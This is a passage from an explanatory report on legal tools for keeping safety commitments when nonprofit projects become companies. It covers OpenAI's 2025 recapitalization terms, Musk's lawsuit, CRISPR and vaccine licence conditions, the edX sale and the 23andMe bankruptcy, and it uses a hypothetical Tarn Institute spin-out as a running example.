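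However, the listing gave the company a financial reserve. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, which would cover that year's commitments and leave $46 billion for wages and other costs. For a while, its directors could delay a release without needing an investor to rescue the company. A young spin-out with five months of cash would have much less time to delay.

### What an outside body needs

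Suppose the Tarn Institute holds a special share in Tarn Bio that lets it block a release until the university laboratory has had the finished model for eight weeks and reported on it. The institute would also need the means to use that power.

The institute needs information before the company has announced a launch date. The laboratory should send its report to the institute and the company at the same time, so that managers cannot edit it first. The charter could also require 60 days' notice of every release and give the institute the right to question the staff who built the model. It should say what happens if the institute does not reply. An institute that has lost its staff will approve everything if silence counts as consent. Treating silence as refusal gives the company a reason to make sure the institute can answer.

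The institute's trustees also need advisers whom Tarn Bio cannot dismiss. Anthropic's trustees at the time of its listing included Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Christopher Stubbs, a physicist; and the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who leads a global health organization. They have plenty of experience with institutions, but Mowshowitz argues that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. Trustees do not have to be able to test a model themselves, but someone who works for them should be able to read a test report and notice that the laboratory received the wrong version. They will also need their own lawyer, because the company's lawyer represents the company's interests.

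If the outside body can remove managers, it should know beforehand who would replace them. It should find at least one person who could run the company for six months, has agreed to do it, and has the respect of the senior engineers. It should also have an explanation ready for the staff on the day of the removal. Some evidence may be confidential, but the body could show it to a few trusted employees under a confidentiality agreement. When OpenAI's directors removed Altman, they named an interim chief executive immediately but had to name a different one two days later, which suggests they had not settled how the company would run without him.

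The company should not be able to cut off the money for this work. If a part-time scientist, a lawyer on call and the trustees' own pay come to $600,000 a year, Tarn Bio could cover five years by putting $3 million into a separate account when it leaves the institute. The charter could require it to refill the account before each new funding round closes. A yearly payment set by Tarn Bio's board would cost less at the start, but the board could halve it in the year the institute first said no.

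If the Tarn Institute also kept ordinary shares in Tarn Bio, it would have a financial reason not to block a release. Its 2 million shares might come to be worth more than everything else it owns, and a blocked release would reduce their value. It could give the special share to a separate trust whose members have no stake in either organization. Or it could keep the special share and sell the ordinary ones over a few years, since its veto no longer depends on them.

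The founders should explain the veto to new employees when hiring them, in the offer letter if possible. The institute could also hold a rehearsal in the first year, on a minor model, in which the laboratory reports an invented problem and the company has to stop the release. That would show whether the report reaches the right people and whether anyone knows how to call the meeting. It would also get the engineers used to somebody outside the company being able to make them wait.

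## Converting a nonprofit: the OpenAI terms

A charity in the United States already has an outside supervisor, whereas a start-up that wants one has to set it up. The charity's supervisor is the state's chief law officer, the *attorney general*, who can sue to protect the charity's assets. If a charity plans to turn its work into a business, the attorney general can object or set conditions for not objecting. The attorneys general of California and Delaware both set conditions before OpenAI converted in October 2025.

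### What charity law protects

In California, a charity holds the assets it accepts in trust and must use them for the purposes stated in its founding document, as though a donor had expressly limited their use. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) sets out the case law. In it, a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations opposed OpenAI's plans.

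In its founding certificate of December 2015, OpenAI described its property as "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes. These were to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology that would benefit the public, and to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable." OpenAI later removed the open-source promise. The petitioners argue that donations made before the change, and anything OpenAI built with them, still had to serve the original purpose. If they are right, a charity can rewrite its purpose only for assets it receives later, so its purpose is harder to change than a company's.

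A charity has no shareholders. Its directors owe loyalty and care to the organization and its purpose, and the attorney general is the main party who can enforce those duties. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general can investigate a charity's deals and require people to testify and hand over documents. Both had a claim to supervise OpenAI because it is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California.

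Like the asset lock on a community interest company, these rules do more to protect the value of a charity's property than to control how it is used. If the Tarn Institute sold its protein models to Tarn Bio, the attorney general could check the price and how the institute spent the money, but charity law alone would not require Tarn Bio to keep the outside tests.

The best-known precedent was also about money. Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations after moving assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s (The Markup, *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company*, 2025). A conversion on those terms can pay the public in full and still leave the business free to drop its safety commitments. With OpenAI, the two attorneys general also asked for terms on who would control the company and how it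 would make safety decisions.

### From donations to capped profits

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit. Altman said in 2015 that seeking a profit would create "misaligned incentives." The founders thought donations could pay for the research, and backers promised $1 billion, though it is unclear how much of that they gave.

Then the cost of computing rose, so in 2019 the nonprofit's board created a company that could take investment, and OpenAI's staff and technology moved into it. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier, according to *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from OpenAI's lawyers to California's attorney general.

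The company capped returns for investors and employees. Any profit above the caps belonged to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. OpenAI warned investors that its duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit, and that it might never make one. The nonprofit received a stake in return for what it handed over, and OpenAI says an independent valuation found the exchange fair. The petitioners, who think the arrangement later failed, still call it "technically acceptable."

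The nonprofit also kept a claim on *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), the technology OpenAI was founded to build. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, but its licence excluded AGI, which OpenAI reserved for the nonprofit to govern. If OpenAI built AGI, the nonprofit's board would decide what to do with it and could choose not to sell it.

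### The first plan and its reversal

After the board tried and failed to dismiss Altman in 2023, investors wanted OpenAI to be a more ordinary company. It raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 on the condition that the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a for-profit business within two years.

That December, OpenAI published a plan for a new public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business." The nonprofit would own shares in the corporation and run charitable projects in fields such as health care, education and science. It would have become a rich foundation with no special power over OpenAI's models.

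Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October, and California's, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. His office wrote to OpenAI on December 6 to ask how it planned to move assets out of the nonprofit and what those assets were worth. The petition followed in April 2025, as did an open letter from Not For Private Gain, a campaign whose organizers include a former OpenAI employee.

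On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI's lawyers also mention talks with both offices, along with the board's deliberations and advice from civic leaders.

The investors' deadline probably helped the two states. A lawsuit from either could have lasted past October 2026, even if OpenAI eventually won. The attorneys general could therefore get concessions without proving in court that the plan was illegal. They would have had much less to bargain with a year after the conversion, when OpenAI no longer needed anything from them.

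### California's memorandum, clause by clause

OpenAI's nonprofit and California's attorney general signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU) on October 27, 2025. The nonprofit made a series of commitments, and in return the attorney general agreed not to object to the *recapitalization*, the exchange of everyone's old interests in the business for shares in the new public benefit corporation (PBC). The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has 28 clauses.

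Under clause 2, only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. It holds these powers through a class of stock called Class N, which is unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting shares of the same name. Clause 7 requires the nonprofit's written approval before the company changes its mission, sells itself or its main assets, creates other shares that can vote on directors, or weakens Class N "by way of merger or otherwise." The quoted words prevent the company from using the method that let a Delaware company avoid a two-thirds vote by changing its legal form.

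These powers last as long as the nonprofit holds its Class N stock, which its own board may choose to give up. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) reports that under the company's charter, a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove directors, though the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit began with 26% of the shares, so if it voted against a removal, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support the removal. The nonprofit would then choose the replacement.

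A bigger weakness is that when the deal closed, every director of the nonprofit but one was also a director of the company. To replace the company's board, they would have to dismiss themselves. Clause 14 requires that, within a year, a second director serve only the nonprofit, and clause 21 requires annual training for the others on their separate duties to each board. The company's chief compliance officer gives the training with outside lawyers.

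Clause 3 gives the company the same mission as the nonprofit, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Clause 4 also requires the company to publish the OpenAI Charter, the organization's 2018 statement of principles, and to use those principles to carry out the mission. The Charter includes an unusual promise that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it.

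A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the OpenAI Charter "one of the key concessions that we got." But as Not For Private Gain points out, the promise to stop and help is missing from the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would bind the company directly. The MOU also doesn't list a change to the Charter among the events that require the nonprofit's approval or 21 days' notice to the state. If OpenAI quietly reworded the promise, the state would have to argue that clause 4 refers to the October 2025 version.

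Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation must balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests. Clause 8 requires OpenAI's charter to make its directors consider only the mission on "safety and security issues." They would therefore violate the charter if they released a model early because a delay would cost $2 billion in sales.

The directors could still reach the same decision for a different reason. The OpenAI Charter also states that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society. A director could sincerely argue that an early release serves the mission because losing the lead to a less careful rival would harm humanity. A court would find it hard to tell that argument from a commercial one that didn't mention money.

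People could also dispute which decisions the clause covers. It clearly covers a vote on whether to release a model that can help design toxins, but a plan to make a chatbot more engaging for lonely users could be seen as a safety question or a product question. Not For Private Gain calls it unfortunate that the rule does not expressly extend to other areas where profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

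Under clause 9, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, not the company. Clause 11 confirms that the committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model passes the tests in OpenAI's own safety framework. So the company cannot avoid the committee's decisions by loosening those tests. A separate contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, and the attorney general must receive a copy of that contract.

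Outsiders will find it hard to determine the full scope of that right. It has to match "current practice" before the conversion, and for details the MOU cites a board resolution of September 15, 2024, which OpenAI had not published when Not For Private Gain wrote its assessment. If the committee used to see a finished model for only two days before launch, the right might guarantee no more than that.

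Clause 10 bars the committee's chair from the company's board. The first chair under the MOU is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives everything its directors receive about safety, so he will usually hear about a planned release in time to act. But the committee's other members can sit on both boards, and the MOU does not prevent them from outvoting him.

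The committee also doesn't get its own staff or budget. Clause 13 partly makes up for this by requiring the company to give the nonprofit the people, models and research it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could use this clause to borrow ten engineers for a month to examine a model, but they would still be the company's employees and would return to their managers afterward.

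**Notice to the state.** The nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to any of these:

- a *change of control*, meaning a sale, merger or share issue that puts the company under new owners
- a change to the company's mission
- a charter amendment that materially reduces the rights of Class N
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review such a change. The 21 days start only when the notice is complete, so if the nonprofit announces a merger on March 1 but leaves out a material fact until March 15, they start on March 15. Clause 11 separately requires notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority but sets no minimum number of days.

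Notice gives the attorney general three weeks to persuade OpenAI to abandon a merger or ask a court to stop it, but no power to veto it. Three weeks is short for a deal of this size, but much better than finding out from the news, which is roughly how the public learned that xAI had dropped its benefit status.

The company must publish a report every year on its progress toward the mission, which is more than Delaware law requires of a public benefit corporation. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's board must be available twice a year.

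The MOU is a contract with no expiry date. Under clause 27, both sides must consent in writing to end it, so OpenAI cannot withdraw alone, as it could from an internal policy. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The MOU sets no fines, so the attorney general would have to ask the court for a remedy.

Enforcement also depends on who is California's attorney general, an elected office. A future attorney general could agree to end the MOU or fail to read the reports. Users, employees and donors have no right under the MOU to step in. The state and the nonprofit are its only parties, so if the nonprofit sold the company, after giving three weeks' notice, the buyer would not automatically owe California anything under the MOU.

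### Delaware's conditions

Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection on October 28, 2025, after hiring her own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to study the deal. Her conditions largely match California's. The nonprofit has power over the company's board, the two have an identical mission, and only that mission counts in safety decisions. The committee can halt releases, and its chair must come from outside the company's board. The nonprofit must also have access to the company's research, models and staff, and the state must get advance notice of significant governance changes.

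California's demand that OpenAI keep its headquarters in the state mattered less to Delaware. The overlap between the two states' other terms is useful because each state can enforce its own terms if the other loses interest. Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom to benefit the public."

### What the nonprofit kept, gained and lost

The table follows Not For Private Gain's comparison of the three structures.

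| | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The nonprofit's board manages it | The company's own board | The nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors, and must approve safety and security decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Governance of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special role for the nonprofit | No special role beyond its safety powers and choice of directors |
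| Investors' returns | Capped | Ordinary shares; no mention of caps | No caps |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% | 26%, then worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Promise to stop and assist a safer rival | In the OpenAI Charter | No mention | In the OpenAI Charter, which the company adopts |
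| Attorneys general supervise | The whole business, through the nonprofit | The nonprofit's charitable projects | The nonprofit's use of its powers, and the agreed conditions |

The new terms on control are far better for the public than the first plan but worse than the old structure. The nonprofit used to run the business but now mostly chooses the people who run it, and it no longer has the right to govern AGI. According to Not For Private Gain, Microsoft's rights used to end at AGI but no longer do under its new agreement. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft will still lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods once AGI is verified or in 2030, whichever comes first.

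Whether the nonprofit came out ahead financially depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps would have let investors and employees take at most $100 billion in total. (OpenAI has not disclosed the real limit.) Ignoring the nonprofit's small old stake and its new warrant, the two arrangements would divide OpenAI's lifetime profits like this:

| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's share with caps | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
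|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

The new stake is worth more to the nonprofit if OpenAI becomes an ordinary success, and much less if it becomes one of the most profitable companies in history. The caps were meant for the second case, to give the public most of the money if AGI made OpenAI's owners extremely rich.

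The *warrant*, a right to receive more shares later, replaces some of what the nonprofit gave up. The nonprofit receives them if the value of OpenAI's shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which takes average growth of about 16.6% a year. OpenAI calls the extra shares "significant" but did not disclose how many there would be.

Not For Private Gain objects that the deadline gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed, including when its safety committee is deciding whether to release a model. This effect is probably small in most years, since a six-week delay hardly matters over 15 years, but it could become serious toward the end. If the shares stood at 9.5 times their starting value with four months left, one successful product could determine whether the nonprofit received the extra shares.

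Clause 8 requires directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests in such a decision, but the nonprofit is an unusual shareholder because it gives its money away. It has promised $25 billion for health research and for technical work to make society more resilient to AI, so a director might believe that a larger endowment serves the mission. The warrant also pays out only when the nonprofit least needs the money, since a tenfold rise would by itself take its original stake to about $1.3 trillion. Extra shares for passing outside safety audits would have given the nonprofit a better reason to be careful.

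### Theft, compromise or necessity

Some critics see the conversion as a seizure of a charity's assets. Musk's lawyer compared it to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, Public Citizen asked both attorneys general to reject an earlier proposal for a $100 billion stake, and argued that OpenAI had clearly been operating as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. It wanted the business to pay for its independence, with the money going to a nonprofit entirely separate from OpenAI.

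Unlike the present nonprofit, a separate one would have had directors with no seats at the company, but on the Blue Cross model it would have had no say over OpenAI's releases. The attorneys general chose to keep a conflicted nonprofit with power over safety rather than create an independent one that had only money. They could have tried to get both independence and power over safety by giving the Class N stock to a board that shared no directors with the company. OpenAI would surely have resisted, but the 2024 funding terms gave it a reason to settle.

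Not For Private Gain still considers the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but calls the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal, mainly because of the safety committee's powers and the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. Its organizers had spent months fighting the plan, which makes their praise for those two terms somewhat more credible.

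OpenAI argues that a charity without enough money for computing power would lose to companies with no charitable mission. In its May 2025 letter, it pointed to Meta's plan to spend up to $65 billion that year and Google's plan to spend $75 billion. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that many potential investors had turned the company down because of its unusual structure, and that those who did invest insisted on changes. The lawyers also rejected the word "conversion" because, they said, the nonprofit would continue to exist and stay in control.

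OpenAI needed capital, but that need did not justify everything in its first plan. It dropped its plan to remove the nonprofit's control and still completed the deal. By May 2026 it was valued at $852 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Investors were evidently willing to accept a nonprofit that appoints the board and can stop a release. OpenAI did not complete a deal that raised the caps instead of removing them, so it is unknown whether investors would have accepted that too.

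### Musk's lawsuit

The attorneys general let OpenAI restructure subject to conditions, but Musk tried to undo the change in court. He had given the nonprofit about $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018 after the other founders refused him control. In August 2024 he sued Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and OpenAI itself in federal court, and he later added Microsoft. By then he owned a competitor, xAI.

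Musk claimed that his gifts had created a *charitable trust*, a legal duty to use the money for a particular charitable purpose, and that the defendants had broken that trust and unjustly enriched themselves. His claim was weak because the gifts lacked a clear written condition. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found the founders' emails about their motives "highly suggestive" but not enough on their own. In March 2025 she called whether a trust existed a "toss-up" and refused to block the restructuring before trial, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025).

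Musk also asked California's attorney general for permission to sue on the state's behalf. A private person who gets this permission, called a *relator*, can use the state's standing instead of having to prove standing as a donor. The attorney general's office refused in April 2025. According to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025), the office wrote that Musk appeared to want the charitable assets for his own use, while a relator generally has no personal stake in the outcome. Two months earlier, Musk had led a group of investors offering $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets.

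The case reached trial in spring 2026. Musk wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their jobs and the for-profit company dismantled. He also asked the court to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit rather than to him, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

On May 18, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. His charitable trust claim had a three-year limit, so it was late if he knew, or should have known, of the alleged breach before August 2021. OpenAI argued that he did, since his direct donations ended in 2017 and OpenAI set up the for-profit company in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said removed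 the profit caps.

The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims as untimely. The claim against Microsoft also failed. Neither she nor the jury decided whether Musk's gifts had created a trust or whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk called the verdict a matter of timing, but OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called it "a substantive one" because, in his view, it showed that Musk had saved up his claims to use against a competitor.

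Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (The Decoder, 2026). The judge suggested he would have a hard time (Fortune, 2026). Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and she had already treated the date when Musk's time limit for suing began to run as a question of fact.

The result is discouraging for donors who hope to enforce a promise when a charity converts in stages. A donor who sued in 2019 would have found it hard to prove a loss, because the nonprofit still controlled its company, had capped investors' profits and had a valuation showing that it received a fair price. By the time the loss was easier to see, OpenAI could argue that the donor should have sued in 2019.

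But unlike a typical donor, Musk had helped run OpenAI and had discussed a for-profit arm with the other founders, so a jury could easily believe that he understood the change early. Someone who gave $10,000 and read the annual newsletter might get more time to sue, but probably couldn't afford a three-week trial against OpenAI.

Donors can avoid some of these problems with a written agreement. Suppose a foundation gives the Tarn Institute $5 million to develop protein models. The agreement could require eight weeks of outside testing for every model built with the money, whoever owns it, and allow the institute to transfer a model only to a company that signs the same condition. It could require 90 days' notice of any transfer, so that the foundation can go to court beforehand. It could also start the time limit for a lawsuit when the institute reports a breach in writing, though state laws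 differ on how far such a term can extend the deadline. The foundation would then have a contract to enforce, instead of having to convince a jury years later of what the parties' emails meant.

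## Writing conditions into licences and sale contracts

Like a donor, a parent organisation can attach written conditions to a project when it licenses or sells the project's work to the new company.

Licensing a patent usually leaves the parent with more control than selling it. The parent still owns a licensed patent, so if the company uses it in ways the licence forbids, the parent can sue for infringement as well as breach of contract. After a sale, the parent has only a contract claim against the buyer.

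A contract can forbid particular uses of the technology and let the parent suspend or end the licence after a breach. It can require the company to impose the same terms on every sublicensee and on anyone who buys the technology, who would otherwise not be bound by them. It can also give a third party, such as a testing laboratory, a right to sue that it would otherwise lack.

Promises without these terms tend to lapse because nobody with the right to object has a reason to. The people who negotiated the deal change jobs, and the parent may be earning royalties from the product it is supposed to restrict. Then the company sells the technology to a firm that never made those promises.

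### A weak clause and a stronger one

Here are two ways the Tarn Institute could license its protein models to Tarn Bio.

| Point | Weak clause | Stronger redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Tarn Bio will use the models responsibly and make reasonable efforts to obtain outside testing before it releases new products. | Tarn Bio shall give nobody outside the company, except the university laboratory, access to a Covered Model until the laboratory has had the finished version for 56 days and has sent its report to Tarn Bio and the institute. |
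| Models covered | "New products," with no definition | A Covered Model is any model that contains a licensed model, derives from one, or learned from the output of one. |
| Buyers and sublicensees | Nothing | Tarn Bio shall not transfer or license a Covered Model to anyone who has not first signed these terms in favor of the institute and the laboratory. |
| Enforcement | Nothing | The institute and the laboratory may each sue in its own name. Tarn Bio shall pay the reasonable legal costs of a claim brought in good faith. |
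| Remedy | Nothing | Either may ask a court to stop a release. After a breach, the institute may suspend the licence for 90 days. After a second breach within three years, it may end the licence. |
| Changes | Nothing | No change takes effect unless the laboratory signs it. |

A 56-day period is easier for a judge to apply than "reasonable efforts", a standard on which honest experts could disagree. The suspension gives the institute a remedy short of ending the licence, which it would hesitate to do because that might destroy the company. Because the laboratory also signed, the institute and the company cannot quietly drop the terms between themselves.

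The definition of a Covered Model includes a successor trained on the old model's answers, so Tarn Bio cannot avoid the conditions by calling that successor new. The definition does not include a model that Tarn Bio builds from scratch, so the conditions will cover less of the company's work as it replaces the institute's technology with its own. To cover those later models, the institute would need either a separate promise about everything Tarn Bio releases or the testing clause in the charter.

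### The Broad Institute's gene-editing licences

The Broad Institute, a research center linked to Harvard and MIT, licenses patents on CRISPR, a tool for editing genes. Its agricultural licences contain three bans, listed in the institute's *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*. Licensees may not use the technology for *gene drives*, which can spread a genetic change through a whole wild population within a few generations. They may not create sterile seeds, which force farmers to buy new seed every year, though they may work on naturally sterile plants. The third ban covers tobacco for smoking. The Broad allows other tobacco research because scientists often use the plant in basic research and can make medicines with it.

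The Broad Institute's medical licences forbid *germline* editing, meaning changes that a person's children would inherit, according to its *Principles for disseminating scientific innovations*. Its licence to the biotechnology company Editas Medicine also barred Editas from altering animal cells to grow organs for human transplants, BioEdge reports.

The Broad has taken some care to pass these terms on. When it combined its patents with those of the seed company DuPont Pioneer, the joint licence kept the agricultural bans, according to the Broad Institute's *Removing a major CRISPR licensing roadblock in agriculture*. Scientists who buy CRISPR materials from the laboratory supplier Sigma-Aldrich also accept a limited licence from the Broad, and its terms cover cells and animals derived from the product.

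Only the Broad and its fellow patent owners can enforce the bans, so a farmer or an ecologist harmed by a gene drive would have no right to do so. The Broad is not publicly known to have sued a licensee or ended a licence over one of these bans, which could mean that everyone has complied or that nobody has checked. An outsider might never hear about a banned laboratory experiment, though sterile seeds would be hard to sell in secret.

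Licensees also give up little by accepting the bans. When the Broad licensed CRISPR to Monsanto, no company had sold sterile-seed crops, and the UN's biodiversity convention had recommended against developing them (Scientific American). Monsanto's acceptance is therefore weak evidence of how a licensee would treat a ban on something it expected to earn $50 million from. The Broad's bans will also start to lose force in the early 2030s, because patents generally expire 20 years after the application.

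Licence conditions are still an easy way to reach many companies before a legislature acts. The scholars quoted by BioEdge want other inventors to copy the Broad Institute's licence bans, but not as a substitute for policymaking. A patent owner can also demand information. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, for example, has planned to enforce gene drive patents against researchers who do not disclose their plans and the safety issues.

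Another of the Broad's terms would suit a spin-out that inherits safety tools. The main licensee for medical uses gets exclusive rights, but after an initial period another company can ask to work on a gene that the main licensee is ignoring. The main licensee then has a set time to respond, for example by announcing that it is already working on that gene (Broad Institute's *Information about licensing CRISPR systems, including for clinical use*). The Tarn Institute could similarly reserve the right to license its toxin-screening software to someone else if Tarn Bio left it unused for a year.

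### Oxford's vaccine and AstraZeneca

In early 2020, scientists at Oxford University planned to offer their COVID-19 vaccine to manufacturers without charging royalties, according to *AstraZeneca's covid-19 (mis)adventure and the future of vaccine equity*. Oxford instead licensed it to one company, AstraZeneca. A supply contract signed by the UK government describes that licence, effective May 17, 2020, as exclusive and gives AstraZeneca the right to sublicense.

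AstraZeneca publicly promised to make no profit on the vaccine during the pandemic, and never to profit from supplying it to low- and middle-income countries. KEI (2022), a campaign group that works on access to medicines, points out that the company never explained how it defined or calculated its costs. MSF's *Governments must demand pharma make all COVID-19 vaccine licensing deals public* cites people who knew the licence as saying that AstraZeneca could charge up to 20% more than the vaccine cost to make. Under that term, a vaccine that cost $3.00 to make could be sold for $3.60 and still count as earning no profit.

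The promise also depended on who could declare the pandemic over. AstraZeneca's contract with Fiocruz, a Brazilian public research body, gave the company the right to do so by July 2021, according to a Financial Times report cited by Science Chronicle (2021). In November 2021 AstraZeneca announced that it would start earning a modest profit on new orders. The World Health Organization kept its emergency declaration in force for another eighteen months, until May 2023.

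Even so, the promise did a lot of good while it lasted. AstraZeneca quoted prices of $3 to $4 a dose, the lowest any company had announced for a potential COVID-19 vaccine at the time (Doctors Without Borders). The vaccine saved more lives than any other in its first year of use. A company that ignored its promise would not have quoted such low prices, although AstraZeneca also had its reputation to consider and had received large sums from governments.

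Oxford could have tied the end date to the World Health Organization's declaration, which neither party controlled. It could also have published the price terms, which would have made it easier for the public to notice if the company broke them. Campaigners repeatedly asked Oxford and AstraZeneca for the licence and did not get even a redacted copy, so the group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines turned to freedom-of-information requests.

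### edX after Harvard and MIT sold it

Harvard and MIT founded edX in 2012 as a nonprofit that offered university courses online. In 2021 they agreed to sell its assets for $800 million to 2U, a publicly traded education company. MIT News' *FAQs on agreement to sell edX to 2U, Inc* lists 2U's commitments, including a free way to take every course without credit, privacy for learners' data, and continued work on Open edX, the open-source software behind the site. 2U could not use sensitive records such as grades unless learners opted in.

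These undertakings were all to last five years. If the period began when the sale closed in November 2021, it ended in November 2026. 2U also made edX a public benefit company, whose charter could outlast the five years. But only shareholders can sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to balance profit with public benefit, and 2U was edX's only shareholder, so enforcing the duty would have required 2U to sue its own subsidiary.

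MIT kept no oversight role. The nonprofit that received the money, now called Axim Collaborative, was supposed to make sure that edX followed the mission and privacy terms. It also kept the Open edX software. This was the safest part of the arrangement, because 2U could not close the software to everyone else even if it neglected it.

2U borrowed heavily for the purchase, which added $42 million a year to its interest costs, according to Class Central's *Harvard and MIT's $800 Million Mistake* (2024). Its share price fell 86%, it laid off staff in several rounds, and in July 2024 it filed for bankruptcy (Josephy). It came out of bankruptcy that September as a private company, according to Schema Knowledgebase's *edX / 2U*.

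A company in US bankruptcy can often, with the court's permission, *reject* a contract that both sides are still performing. The other side can then claim damages, but may recover only a small fraction of them. Harvard told its faculty that 2U's bankruptcy filing would not affect students or courses, and there is no public sign that 2U rejected the edX undertakings. A parent should still plan for that possibility. Licensing is also safer than selling in a bankruptcy, because courts generally do not let a bankrupt company transfer an ordinary patent licence to a buyer without the patent owner's consent.

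The record since the sale is mixed. Early on, 27 of 2U's roughly 80 university partners agreed to offer free open courses on edX for the first time, according to Inside Higher Ed. But Schema Knowledgebase describes edX as running its own version of the software and finds no confirmation that 2U keeps up with the community's releases. That seems inconsistent with a promise to "participate actively" in improving the code, though the phrase is too vague to prove a breach. The public can check whether a free course is available but not how 2U uses learners' grades, which only 2U and perhaps Axim can see.

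Five years is also a strange length for a promise about a nonprofit's purpose. Harvard and MIT may have been unable to get more from a buyer that was about to take on so much debt. It would be better for a safety commitment to last until a specific event, such as the company deleting the last model it received.

### 23andMe's customers in bankruptcy court

When the genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, it held DNA data from 15 million customers. Unlike DeepMind's pledge about patient data, 23andMe's privacy policy covered a change of owner, but it allowed the data to go to the buyer.

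US bankruptcy law requires a *consumer privacy ombudsman* only for some sales of personal data. The ombudsman is independent and reports to the court on how a sale would affect customers. 23andMe at first planned not to ask for one, and the law firm White and Williams considers that position to have had a legal basis. The company then offered to hire its own "customer data representative" to check that a sale followed its existing policies. After more than 25 states objected that the company wanted someone to "tell this court everything is fine," the court appointed an ombudsman, according to Claims Journal's *23andMe Will Have Court-Appointed Overseer for Genetic Data in Bankruptcy* (2025).

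The ombudsman released a report of more than 200 pages that June (Loeb & Loeb's *23andMe Bankruptcy* (2025)). It endorsed asking customers for affirmative consent, as state officials and members of Congress had urged. Nearly 30 attorneys general had also sued to block the sale (Privacy Daily's *23andMe Expects Sale to Former CEO Will Close in Coming Weeks* (2025)).

The drug maker Regeneron had offered $256 million, but TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit set up by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, won with $305 million (White and Williams' *Bankruptcy Court Issues Order Approving 23andMe Sale*). TTAM agreed to create a privacy advisory board and to report to the attorneys general every year. It also kept customers' existing rights to delete their data and withdraw from research (Utah Attorney General). Nearly 20 states then dropped their opposition, but California, Texas and Tennessee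 continued to object (Privacy Daily's *Nearly 20 States Bless 23andMe Sale After New Buyer Announced* (2025)).

The court approved the sale on June 27, 2025, subject to the terms the states had negotiated, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Supports Proposed Sale of 23andMe*. Customers had to act to take their data out, although the ombudsman had endorsed asking them before it moved. They still got more protection than the company's own policy had given them, because state officials could appear in court and a judge had to approve the sale before the company got its money.

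A spin-out's parent probably cannot count on similar help from the states. Attorneys general had a strong reason to intervene in 23andMe's bankruptcy because millions of voters had given the company saliva samples. Thirty states are very unlikely to join a bankruptcy case to preserve eight weeks of testing for a protein model, so the parent would need its own right to be heard in the case.

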